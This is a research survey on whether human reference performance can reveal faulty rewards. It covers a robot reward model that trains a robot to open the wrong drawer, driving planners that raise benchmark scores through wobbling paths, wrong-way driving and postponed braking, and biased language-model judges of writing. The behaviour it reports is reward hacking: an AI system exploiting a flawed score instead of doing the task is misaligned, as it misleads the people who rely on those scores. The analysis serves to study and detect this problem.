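When an agent circles, the score it is trained on is not always faulty. Toromanoff and colleagues saw agents in Bank Heist collect the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. That strategy scores poorly compared with good human play, so unless reward clipping reverses that ranking, the agents were stuck and a better optimiser would leave the loop. Comparing an agent's score with a human's can therefore help distinguish poor optimisation from a faulty score, since both can produce the same circling.

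Demonstrations could help with CoastRunners by replacing the faulty score, which is a different role from the one they played in Montezuma's Revenge. OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate people, since nearly all of them would try to complete the course. Salimans and Chen's method of starting the agent at points along a human demonstration would probably not have been enough, because an agent that still maximised points could leave the human's route for the lagoon.

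### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Both games calculate their scores by fixed rules, but robot developers increasingly use learned reward models, which score camera images of the robot at work. The drawer experiment in *CriticHack* shows that such a model can pass two common checks and still train a robot to do the wrong thing.

In the simulated task, the robot has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. A run counts as opening the wrong drawer if it fails at this and instead pulls the upper drawer, which is already partly open, more than 20 mm further. The reward model, Robometer, receives eight images and the instruction and estimates the probability of success. The simulator separately measures which drawer moved. Before training with rewards, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of 512 runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

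The first common check is whether the reward model separates successes from failures. Robometer passed, ranking a success above a failure 85% of the time, where chance is 50%. The overall figure is high because in 352 of the 424 failures the robot opened neither drawer far enough to count, and Robometer ranked successes above these 91.4% of the time. In the other 72 failures the robot opened the wrong drawer, and Robometer ranked successes above these only 53.9% of the time. Its scores seem to reflect the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction names.

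The second check is whether the success rate rises during training. It rose, but the share of wrong-drawer runs rose slightly more. As a control, Luo and colleagues trained the same initial policy in the same way on the simulator's measurement of how far the correct drawer had opened. They then ran the policies on a physical robot arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

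| Reward used in training | Simulated success | Simulated wrong drawer | Physical success | Physical wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Re-rendered Robometer | +14.1 points | +1.9 points | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The control shows that the optimiser could learn the task, so the reward caused the additional wrong-drawer runs. The increase of 1.6 points under the true measurement could be due to chance. Wrong-drawer runs increased in all five simulated training runs with Robometer. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer runs by 11.6 points. On the physical robot, training with Robometer nearly tripled wrong-drawer runs.

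Training could make wrong-drawer runs more common even though Robometer scored them slightly lower than successes. Its average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer runs and 0.32 for all runs together. Gentle training that favours high scores makes each outcome more common roughly in proportion to how far its average score exceeds the overall average. That difference is 0.32 for successes and 0.29 for wrong-drawer runs, so both replace the low-scoring runs at nearly the same rate.

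Stronger optimisation can reverse the gains. In a simpler experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the robot's policy and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise sequences, each of which makes the policy behave differently. In one training run with Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, and wrong-drawer attempts rose from 8 to 54. Training on true completion from the same starting point produced 54 successes.

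### Predicting the failure before training

Luo and colleagues could use this explanation to make predictions because it requires only the scores of the robot's runs from before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube lay nearby as a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one. The relevant comparison was therefore of those two outcomes with each other, rather than with the average of all runs.

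The researchers tried three arrangements of the cubes and predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in only one. In that arrangement, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, and training on these scores raised the share of runs ending in a wrong stack from 20% to 69%. In the other two, wrong stacks disappeared and the success rate rose to 88% and 84%. Training on the true outcome eliminated wrong stacks in all three.

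This check before training takes 120 to 512 runs of the initial policy, while one round of training takes 5,040. Where no simulator is available, a person can label the runs from video. Seven of the nine correct predictions were made before training. On the videos from the physical robot, the initial policy's wrong-drawer runs averaged 0.59, its successful runs 0.34 and all runs 0.10, so the check would have given a warning there too.

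In a simulator, the same reasoning suggests a repair. After each run, the researchers moved every object that the instruction did not name back to its original place, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. The robot then gets no reward for moving the wrong drawer. The last row of the drawer table shows that this worked about as well as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, it raised success from 19% to 82% and left no wrong stacks.

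*CriticHack* tests how a reward model scores a robot's own failures compared with the runs they can replace. It does not compare the robot with a human reference, which might well have missed the problem that the failures revealed. If Robometer had scored a person's correct demonstration at about 0.64, like the robot's own successes, the person would have beaten the policy's average both before training (0.32) and after it (about 0.46). Under the verification test, both results would have supported more optimisation, even as the robot opened the wrong drawer more and more often. The evidence is limited to two simulated tasks, with physical trials for only one.

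### Training a new policy on the same reward

The check on one policy's failures gives little information about a different policy, which may fail in other ways. McKinney and colleagues studied this in simulated tasks with a known true reward. They trained a reward model on comparisons between pieces of behaviour while a policy learned from that model and supplied new behaviour to compare. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from a random start.

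In one experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, researchers varied how long they trained the first policy alongside the reward model, from 1 million to 8 million steps. Longer training improved the first policy, but new policies trained on the finished reward model did worse, so judging reward models by the first policy's performance would have meant choosing a worse one. The researchers suggest that the better first policy produced mostly good running, which left the reward model with few examples of the bad behaviour common early in training.

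An experiment in a small grid world showed another cause. The agent earned its true reward by staying in one of two rooms, so the first policy rarely visited the other room, and the reward model had little data about it. A single model sometimes gave false high rewards there. Some new policies did much better than the first, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, the false rewards shrank and every new policy did at least as well as the first.

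The tasks were simple and the comparisons came from a formula instead of people, so averaging several models may help less elsewhere. The experiments do show that a good policy is only weak evidence that the reward function that trained it is good. Even if the first policy performs as well as a person, and the reward model scores both highly, a new policy may find behaviour that neither showed. Retraining can expose errors in the reward model, but it requires another full training run. Somebody still has to judge the new policy by another standard, because its learned reward will probably be high whether or not it behaves well.

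## Driving benchmarks that score logged human drivers

Self-driving car researchers can judge a trained policy against recordings of people doing the whole task in real traffic. Some benchmarks use one fixed function to score both these recordings and planners, which are policies that take in what the car senses and return the path it should drive over the next few seconds. The human and the planner start from the same moment in the same scene, so researchers can make the score comparison used in the optimization verification test thousands of times. But the test also requires a judgement of whether the human drove better, which these benchmarks do not collect.

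### How NAVSIM scores a drive

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, introduced a benchmark that draws on 120 hours of recorded driving. For each test scene, a planner receives camera images, laser scans, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, straight or right. It returns a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation then steers a model of the car along this path, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The human driver's recorded path gets a score from the same formula:

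collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × margin + 2 × comfort) / 12.

Each of the five marks lies between 0 and 1.

- Collision is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian.
- Road is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- Progress is the distance the car covers along its route, divided by the distance that a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed found it could safely cover. Anything above 1 counts as 1.
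- Margin is 0 if the time to collision ever gets too short, meaning that the car would soon hit someone if it kept its speed and heading. Otherwise it is 1.
- Comfort is 1 if the car's acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose PDM-Closed could cover 40 metres and the car covers 30, smoothly and at a safe distance from everyone. The car's progress is 0.75 and its score is (3.75 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.896, or 89.6 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. If it also gets too close to another car, the score drops to (3.75 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.479. If a corner of the car leaves the road, the whole score is 0.

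The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from PDM-Closed and an earlier planning competition. Dauner and colleagues found that the top three entries in their 2024 competition kept their places when all three weights were equal.

### Why the human driver scores 94.8

On the main test set of about 12,000 scenes, the human drivers average 94.8. They have full marks for collisions, for staying on the road and for the safety margin, 99.9 for comfort, and 87.5 for progress. Since they incur no penalties, their average marks can go straight into the formula:

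(5 × 87.5 + 5 × 100 + 2 × 99.9) / 12 = 94.8.

Progress accounts for practically all of the missing 5.2 points.

The full marks are less impressive than they look, because Dauner and colleagues removed every scene in which the human scored below 80. They wanted each scene to have an acceptable solution, and they wanted to discard scenes with bad annotations, such as a misplaced box around another vehicle. Under the formula, a driver who hits something or leaves the road scores at most 50, and one who breaches the margin scores at most (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 58. No scene with such a fault could enter the test set, so the human's marks for these three rules had to be perfect. Before the selection, the human average was 91. (The selection also removed scenes that a car could handle by simply keeping its speed and heading.)

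Progress could vary more freely. With no other fault, a human with a progress mark of only 52 would still have reached 80 overall. An average progress mark of 87.5 might mean that people drive too timidly or that the score demands too much haste. If two drivers each cover 35 metres where PDM-Closed found 40 to be safe, both score 94.8 overall, even if one is looking at a phone and the other has seen a child near the kerb. Only someone who watches the two drives can tell that the first driver deserves to lose marks and the second does not.

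The average score does not show that people are slower than PDM-Closed. Progress is capped at 1, so a driver who covers 20% more ground than PDM-Closed in half of the scenes and 20% less in the other half averages 90 out of 100.

The standard is open to some doubt. PDM-Closed reads the exact positions of other road users from the dataset, yet *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists its overall score as 89.1, below the human's. On the harder scenes of the benchmark's second version, PDM-Closed gets full marks for progress but only 93.5 for the margin and 87.7 for comfort. A driver who keeps a safe distance and brakes gently might well cover less ground. Dauner and colleagues also acknowledge that the score ignores stop signs and traffic lights, so obeying them can only reduce a driver's progress.

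### Planners that score as high as the human

In 2024, the best of the planners that Dauner and colleagues tested themselves scored 84.0, nearly 11 points below the human. If a planner could have produced the human's path, then by the reasoning of the verification test this gap is a lower bound on the optimiser shortfall. Any planner can output that path, but it has to commit to four seconds of driving after one look at the scene, while the human kept watching the road, so part of the gap may have been impossible to close. These planners also mostly learned to copy human drivers, so nobody had yet tried to maximise the score with them.

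Researchers have since trained planners directly on the score. The table gives results on the same test set. "At least" marks the lowest average that could have produced the published score.

| Driver or planner | Score | Progress | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| TransFuser (2024 result) | 84.0 | 79.2 | 92.8 |
| SimWAM (2026) | 91.9 | 86.5 | 96.1 |
| Vault (2026) | 94.6 | 92.9 | at least 94 |
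| DriveZero-Scale (2026) | 95.3 | at least 91 | 97.3 |
| TerraTransfer++ (2026) | 95.5 | at least 96 | 92.2 |

SimWAM, which Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained first on human driving and then on a driving reward, still makes slightly less progress than the human. Vault, by Xing, Ke and colleagues (2026), makes much more progress than the human. During training, it collects its own plans that get full marks from the official scorer and learns from them alongside the human's path. The planner then proposes 1,024 paths for each scene and drives the one it predicts will score highest. Its comfort score is 99.0, slightly below the human's.

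Xiong and colleagues trained TerraTransfer++ without having it copy human paths. They first trained a policy by self-play, in a simulator where the same policy controls every car, and then trained a camera-based planner to reproduce the policy's behaviour. The planner scores 0.7 points higher than the human. It gains about 4 points from extra progress but loses about 3 because it breaches the safety margin in 7.8% of the scenes.

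A passenger might reasonably refuse this trade. If so, the human drives better and the score wrongly ranks the planner higher. If passengers would accept it, the planner drives better than the human, and the human reference can no longer separate the two faults. The pair can test the weights because each drive is better on one feature. But someone still has to judge which drive is better, and the margin marks help little because the way the scenes were selected guaranteed the human a perfect mark.

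### Excusing the rules that the human broke

The second version of the benchmark relies on the human in a different way. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added rules to the score, among them driving on the correct side and stopping at red lights. They also wrote a filter that drops a penalty whenever the human broke the same rule in the same scene. Let f(m) be the planner's mark for rule m, or 1 if the human broke that rule. The score of a drive is then

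∏ f(m) × Σ w(m) f(m) / Σ w(m).

The product covers four rules, against collisions, leaving the road, driving against traffic and running red lights. The sum gives progress and the safety margin a weight of 5 each, and lane keeping and two comfort marks a weight of 2 each.

Cao and colleagues introduced the filter because a rule can be wrong for a particular scene. For example, when a delivery van blocks the lane, the human may pass it on the wrong side of the road. The direction rule gives a mark of 0 to a car that covers 6 metres or more against the traffic within a second. Without the filter, that mark would reduce the whole scene's score to 0 for a planner that overtakes the van as the human did, but the filter removes the penalty.

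The first version of NAVSIM removed scenes in which the human seemed to crash, and the second excuses the planner from any rule the human seemed to break. Both assume that the rule is at fault in such cases. For collisions, this is almost certainly right. Xiong and colleagues cite American crash statistics that imply about one collision in 16,000 hours of driving, and the dataset behind NAVSIM contains 120 hours, so a collision scored against a recorded human is probably the result of a bad annotation.

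The assumption is weaker for the other rules, because people often drift out of their lane or brake too hard. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, since "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety". The filter also exempts worse violations than the human's. In the scene with the van, a planner that stays on the wrong side long after passing the van gets the same exemption as one that pulls back in.

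How a benchmark treats the human driver can affect scores more than the differences between planners do. Researchers later corrected the benchmark's scoring code, which changed how the filter works. Xing and colleagues scored the same planner with both versions and got 88.3 with the original code and 91.2 with the corrected code, a difference they attribute to the scoring change. The three planners they compare it with scored 90.1, 90.4 and 91.0, all between those two results, so mixing scores from the two versions could easily produce a wrong ranking. Cao and colleagues had already warned that switching the filter on or off affects the results, and they ask researchers to submit planners to the official leaderboard instead of scoring them themselves.

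After scoring a planner in the original scene, the second version tests it again from nearby positions with computer-generated camera images. Nobody drove from those positions, so there is no human path to score, and the comparison in *TerraTransfer++* has no human result for this test. The planner scores 59.4 on it, far below its 95.5 on the first version.

### What higher scores do to the driving

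In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined whether planners that score higher also drive better. In one scene, the planner DiffusionDrive v2 proposed a visibly wobbling path and scored 0.979, while the human driver scored 0.878. The planner's earlier version, which had learned by copying people, scored 0.874.

The gap comes entirely from progress. Under the formula, a driver who breaks any of the other rules cannot score as high as 0.878, so all three had full marks for everything else. Their progress marks must have been about 0.95 for the wobbling plan, 0.71 for the human and 0.70 for the earlier version. The wobble lost no marks because the scorer measures how the simulated car moves after a controller has tried to follow the planner's path, which smooths out much of the wobble.

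Zhu and colleagues chose this scene and six similar ones to illustrate the problem. On average, the human still scores much higher, with 0.899 on a set of 450 hard scenes against 0.704 for the first version of DiffusionDrive and 0.733 for the second.

To test how much the score depends on smoothness, the researchers straightened the planner's paths. This removed 70–74% of the wobble, measured by how much the direction of travel changes from one step to the next, but moved the average score by less than 0.01. Another planner, Qwen-Drive, planned abrupt changes of speed. Spreading these out cut the sharpest ones by nearly half but changed the average score by only 0.0002. Across all the planners tested, plans failed the comfort check in 0.14% of cases, so it has almost no influence on which plan scores highest. In 274 of the 450 hard scenes, several of DiffusionDrive v2's 800 candidate plans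 tied for the highest score, although some of the tied plans wobbled far more than others.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the comfort pass mark with three finer scales that also distinguish between acceptable drives. This helped only a little, as the newer version of DiffusionDrive kept 65–98% of its lead over the older one. All three scales still measured the motion after the controller had smoothed it.

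The benchmark's code also checks whether the car is driving against the traffic, but the original score gives the result a weight of zero. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths with the same speeds, in which one path followed the route and the other lay 1.75 or 3.5 metres to the side, in an oncoming lane. The wrong-way paths covered an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, yet their scores differed from those of the correct paths by an average of only 0.00002. They would have scored 0.797 lower if the direction check had counted as a penalty like the one for leaving the road.

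An optimiser might not exploit such a gap, so the researchers compared planners before and after reinforcement learning with rewards based on the score. The table lists their scores out of 100 on the main test set and the wobble of their plans in radians.

| Planner | Score before | Score after | Wobble before | Wobble after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 86.3 | 90.5 | 0.50 | 1.69 |
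| ReCogDrive, large | 86.9 | 90.3 | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 | 90.5 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive (v1 and v2) | 88.1 | 90.9 | 0.62 | 1.99 |
| NoRD | 73.8 | 84.6 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

All five planners scored higher after training. But their wobble roughly tripled for DiffusionDrive and the smaller ReCogDrive, and more than doubled for the larger ReCogDrive. Their marks for driving on the correct side fell, for example from 98.0 to 96.7 for the smaller ReCogDrive. These drops are small, but the score did not penalise them.

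The human outscored all five planners on average both before and after the training. A team that applied the verification test would have blamed the optimiser both times and kept training on a score that the wobble barely affects. Similarly, the robot in *CriticHack* became more successful while opening the wrong drawer more often.

NoRD is a counterexample. Its reward came from the same score, yet after training it wobbled less and kept to the correct side more often (96.3, up from 94.6). Zhu and colleagues note that it started from a much lower score and so had more room to improve. NoRD also chooses its paths from a fixed set taken from human driving, which may have kept it away from strange plans, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

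NoRD's results also show how an average can mislead. Its average progress score rose by about 9 points, although its plans became slightly slower and shorter. The scorer sets progress to zero whenever a car hits someone or leaves the road, and NoRD avoided both in 92.3% of scenes, up from 81.7%. In the scenes where it avoided both, its progress hardly changed.

Adding the missing rule can help. TOAD, a method that searches for higher-scoring plans while the car is driving, chose plans with worse direction marks when it took the one with the highest predicted score. Under the second version of the score, which counts direction as a penalty, the direction marks of the plans it drove rose slightly. But each added rule covers only the fault that somebody noticed. On the second version's test, reinforcement learning cut the smaller ReCogDrive's mark for consistency between successive plans from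 76 to 33, but the combined score barely changed because the marks for progress and for staying on the road rose.

### Gains that depend on how the car follows the plan

In NAVSIM, a planner plans only once per scene, but a real car replans every fraction of a second, and each new plan starts from wherever the last one took the car. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran five systems in a simulator that let the systems replan every half second for four seconds. They used 288 scenes, chosen because another planner had failed in similar ones.

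Each planner ran in two ways. In the first, a controller steered the simulated car along the plan, as in NAVSIM. In the second, called playback, the simulator put the car exactly at the planned positions. The table shows how much reinforcement learning or, for TOAD, the search changed the score out of 100.

| Planner | Change with controller | Change with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | +21.8 | −23.6 |
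| ReCogDrive, large | +15.8 | −20.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | +13.6 | −38.8 |
| NoRD | +18.6 | +15.6 |
| TOAD | +7.3 | +9.3 |

For three of the five models, the same training appears to improve driving greatly under one method and make it much worse under the other. Training reduced the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but increased it from 26 to 111 with playback.

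The reversal seems to require repeated planning. When Qwen-Drive carried out only its first plan, switching from the controller to playback changed the trained version's score by just 0.005 on a scale of 0 to 1. With playback and a new plan every half second, the trained version kept postponing its braking. In an earlier playback run, about 83% of its plans showed the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead, just after a new plan would replace them. But the new plan usually gave a higher speed for the same moment than the old one had. In 196 scenes, all seven revisions raised the planned speed, compared with one scene before training. In one of these runs, the car sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds and left the road. The version without reinforcement learning stayed on the road in the same scene.

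The result shows that a gain in score depends on both the planner and how its plans are carried out. Scores from playback are not simply more accurate than scores from a controller, because playback moves the car unrealistically and real cars have controllers. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a controller that makes an imperfect plan drivable is working as intended. The experiment did not isolate which part of the planners' output the controller suppressed, and it covered only short, difficult scenes in which the other road users did not react.

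A team could not have learned any of this from the recorded human's score, because that score comes from a single drive with no replanning and does not depend on how a planner would respond to its own mistakes.

### Measuring distance from the human

Before NAVSIM, researchers usually compared a planner with a human by measuring the average distance between their paths. This treats the human's path as the only correct answer, like the transcript in Ng's speech example. Scoring both paths allows other paths to be good too, as with the helicopter pilot's landing.

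Suppose a human driver steers around a parked van. One planner waits behind the van and ends up 30 metres behind the human. Another follows the human's path half a metre too far to the right and clips the van. Measured by distance from the human's position, the second planner is much better. Under NAVSIM's formula, it scores 0, while the first loses points only for progress.

Matching a human path can also be too easy a test. Dauner and colleagues report that about three quarters of the scenes in nuScenes, an older benchmark, involve simple straight driving. A planner that used only the car's own motion, with no camera input, matched the best results there for distance from the human path. On NAVSIM, a similar planner scored 65.6, against about 84 for planners that used sensor data.

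Researchers can check either measure against closed-loop driving, in which a planner drives through a simulator and its own actions affect what happens next. Cao and colleagues did this with 83 rule-based and learned planners in a simulator called nuPlan. The average distance from the human and nuPlan's own distance-based score had almost no correlation with closed-loop performance. Their new score had a correlation of 0.83 (R² = 0.7) with a single stage of testing, and adding a second stage that starts from nearby positions raised it to 0.89 (R² = 0.8).

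Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and the simulator Bench2Drive. For eight planners, the rankings by NAVSIM score and by closed-loop driving score had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. For seven planners with distance results, they report a correlation of −0.36 between distance and driving score. A distance measure that ranked the planners perfectly would give −1, because a smaller distance should mean better driving. The results in their table give about −0.14 instead, but with so few planners neither figure differs reliably from zero.

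The second-closest planner to the human driver was second best in the simulator, but the closest was second worst. SafeDrive, a cautious planner, had the clearest mismatch between its NAVSIM score and its simulator result. It had the best marks of the eight for collisions, staying on the road and safety margin, and the third-highest NAVSIM score overall, but it came fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's penalties for driving too slowly. Of the individual marks, progress best predicted closed-loop performance (0.83). The collision mark was a much weaker predictor (0.45), partly because all eight planners had nearly perfect ones.

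This gives some support to the weight NAVSIM puts on progress, and so to the view that the human's 87.5 reflects a real shortcoming. But the support comes from a simulator whose designers also chose to penalise slow driving. The nuPlan results have a similar weakness, because nuPlan's closed-loop score uses many of the same rules as NAVSIM's. Neither comparison shows that people would prefer the faster drive, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts how a car performs on real roads.

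A high correlation across planners is also weak evidence of what happens when a team trains one planner on the score. The eight planners in the Bench2Drive comparison differ in their designs, sensors and training data, and better systems tend to do well on both tests. Within a single planner, the two scores can move in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive's NAVSIM score from 87.9 to 90.5, while its closed-loop score with playback fell from 78.7 to 39.8.

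## Human-written text as a check on automatic judges

Readers can compare two texts in a few minutes, so researchers who study writing can ask them whether the person did better than the model, a judgement the driving benchmarks lack. Researchers need this judgement because developers train language models on the scores of automatic judges, and 2026 studies of these judges conflict. In one study, the judges ranked models' writing above that of experts. In another, they ranked people's summaries above those of all five models tested.

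### How a judge scores text

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two common kinds of judge. A reward model is a network that learns from pairs of answers that people have compared, and gives a new answer a single score. The other kind is an ordinary language model, which developers prompt with the user's question and two answers, asking for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. Neither judge measures only the probability of the text, which proved a poor guide to quality among the translations that a model scored highest.

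A judge can also grade with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that another language model often writes for each task. Suppose a rubric for an abstract gives accuracy a weight of 0.5, clarity 0.3 and brevity 0.2. An abstract that scores 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 on these gets 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.6.

Developers train on these scores because no program can check whether an essay is good, and human ratings are expensive. The model writes answers, the judge scores them, and the optimiser makes the high-scoring answers more probable, often over thousands of rounds. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while language models' ratings have little noise but strong bias. For example, models tend to favour their own answers. Averaging many ratings reduces noise but not bias, so a long training run can teach the model to write whatever the judge's bias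 favours.

If readers prefer a human text to the model's text but an automatic judge scores the model's text higher, the judge has made an error. Comparing the two texts can therefore reveal a bias in the judge before training starts.

### Judges that rank models above experts

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran this check on academic writing. They removed one section from a published paper, such as the abstract or the conclusion, and had a language model write a replacement of about the same length from the rest of the paper. The original section served as the human reference. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each acted as both writer and judge.

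In the simplest version, the judge read the rest of the paper and the two candidate sections and picked the better one. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same section won both times. The model's section won in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases (33 to 44 of 52), depending on the writer and the judge. The 52 test sections came from only 13 papers.

Grading with rubrics made the result more extreme, and the model's section scored higher every time. The rubrics had become checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A model that wrote what Li and colleagues call a "mini-paper", a section packed with material from the whole paper, met more of the criteria than an expert who had left out what readers would find elsewhere in the paper.

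These are scoring errors if the experts' sections are better. Li and colleagues assumed they are and did not ask readers to compare the two versions.

### Repairing the rubrics

To fix this, they changed the instructions that a language model follows when writing the rubrics. They began with instructions that asked for criteria specific to each paper, and measured the gap between the scores of the human-written and model-written sections. Another language model, Kimi K2.6, then received the average scores and the judge's reasons, with the worst cases first, and rewrote the instructions to widen the gap. The researchers told it to do so "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". They repeated this seven times with eight papers and checked each version on five others.

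On the five unseen papers, the gap between the human sections' average score and the model's rose from −4.2 points (model ahead) to a peak of +2.76 (humans ahead) on a scale of 0 to 10. The human average rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7, so most of the change came from lower scores for the model's sections. (The averages of 5.0 and 2.7 differ by 2.3, so they probably come from a version other than the best one.) In this experiment, a single model, Muse Spark 1.1, wrote the model sections and the rubrics and did the scoring, but the human sections also scored higher when GPT-5.6 was the judge and used repaired rubrics.

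The best instructions treat material that belongs in another section as a severe fault. They give this criterion 35–40% of the weight, and one minor breach caps its score at 5 out of 10. Leaving out important details counts as good judgement.

Li and colleagues then trained a mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the repaired rubrics. On a scale where the human section scores 10, the first round of training raised the model's score from 8.1 to 11.0. They then repeated the repair, comparing the trained model's writing with human writing to find its remaining faults. On this second set of rubrics, the trained model scored 7.0, down from 10.4 before training, a loss the first set had not revealed. After further training on both sets, the model scored 11.3 on the first and 10.4 on the second.

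### Quality or signs of human authorship

Like a reward function fitted to a pilot's flights, the repaired rubrics could favour whatever is more common in the examples that shaped them, whether or not readers care about it. The best instructions even say that a rubric must separate excellent human writing from competent model writing. Testing on unseen papers cannot rule out this bias, because most researchers may share the same habits.

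The repaired instructions count exact results in an abstract as a fault, apart from broad gains. This rule already looks doubtful, because some readers in *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how people judge research abstracts, criticised the human-written ones for lacking numbers.

Other evidence suggests that the rubrics do track quality. Kimi K2.6 never saw the sections, so it could not easily pick up habits of wording. The human lead over GPT-5.6 also grew with the quality of the human paper, from 0.37 points for weak papers to 0.95 for average and 1.39 for strong ones. If the rubrics only detected human authorship, these leads should be about equal. But the paper measures writing quality with ratings by Muse Spark 1.1, which also chose the 13 reference papers from 400, so this is partly a comparison of one automatic judge with another. And weak human papers still beat GPT-5.6, which could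 mean that the rubrics partly reward human authorship.

A similar experiment on fiction gives better evidence because its references came from novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners, whose reputation did not depend on a model's rating. Training on the story rubrics raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 2.8 to 8.2 but made its style less like the novelists' in several ways. For example, its average sentence grew from 13 to 27 words, while the novelists averaged 17. A story could therefore score well without the surface features of human prose. The researchers later added a reward for matching the human text on features such as sentence length and semicolon use. This reward does favour signs of human authorship, and it brought the average sentence down to 20 words without changing the rubric score.

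The most direct evidence came from blind comparisons, in which the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and its stories by 19 to 1. Higher rubric scores thus came with better writing, at least when the starting model was weak. But the researchers were the only readers, and they never compared the trained model's writing with the human originals.

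Such a comparison would help interpret the paper's final results. On the second set of rubrics, eight of the ten models tested outscored the human sections, with GPT-5.6 at 11.5 against the human's 10. The human still ranks first overall because each writer's result is its lowest score across three sets of rubrics, and every model scores below 10 on at least one. If the human sections are better, the second set still has the fault the repair was meant to remove. If they are not, the repair's premise is wrong for some papers.

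### Summaries in which people win

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, asked readers to compare human summaries of Chinese novels, scientific papers, news, recorded talks and European Union laws with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Readers saw the source and six unlabelled summaries, rated each summary on four qualities and then ranked all six. In head-to-head comparisons based on these rankings, the human summary beat each model in 66–90% of cases.

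The same five models then acted as judges, and the researchers discarded each model's ratings of its own summaries. These judges preferred the human summary 70–95% of the time. By the verification test, this result suggests that the optimiser is at fault, although the judges may still overrate some summary that no model has yet written.

The human summaries came out ahead because of their content. On a scale of 1 to 5, readers rated them 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the model summaries for informativeness and faithfulness to the source. They rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 higher for coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points.

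The models might have seen the older human summaries during training, so the researchers paid 81 people to write 120 new ones without AI tools. With the new summaries, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five kinds of text. For popular accounts of scientific papers, the lead in informativeness rose from 0.34 to 0.43 points.

Those popular accounts also show that a scoring rule can reverse the result. Liu and colleagues ran programs that split a summary into claims and checked each one. When the programs checked claims only against the original paper, the human accounts scored below the average model, because their writers had added background knowledge that was not in the paper. When the programs could also search the web, the human accounts regained their lead.

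### Stories that readers rated alike

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared 100 short stories by Reddit users with 100 by five language models. Volunteers rated them from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them. The models' stories had slightly higher averages on ten qualities, but the difference was statistically significant only for authenticity and elaboration. For overall creativity, the averages were 3.16 for people and 3.27 for models.

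The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the models' stories significantly higher than the human-written ones on all 11 qualities, and gave every model story full marks on six. Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge is strongly biased towards machine-written text, but their averages support a milder conclusion. For overall creativity, the judge's gap between the two groups was 0.10 points, almost the same as the readers' 0.11, and it was significant mainly because the judge's scores hardly varied. The bias is clearer for fluency, where the judge's gap was 0.57 and the readers' 0.19.

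The judge was also bad at telling good human stories from weaker ones. Its ranking correlated with the readers' ranking at only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The readers' averages are noisy, since each story received about two ratings. Most readers were native Italian speakers who could choose to read a machine translation, which may have hidden differences in style.

Readers did not prefer the Reddit stories, so they cannot serve as a human reference. The judge's higher scores for the models are therefore not scoring errors under the verification test, although its full marks leave an optimiser no room to raise the score.

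### Why the results differ

| | Paper sections | Summaries | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | Researchers | Professionals, crowd workers and experts | Reddit users |
| Judges | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 | Five models, excluding ratings of their own work | Llama 3.3 70B |
| What they rated | Overall quality, or a rubric | Four qualities, then an overall ranking | 11 qualities, one at a time |
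| Readers' view | Not collected for human against model | Human better in 66–90% of comparisons | Little difference |
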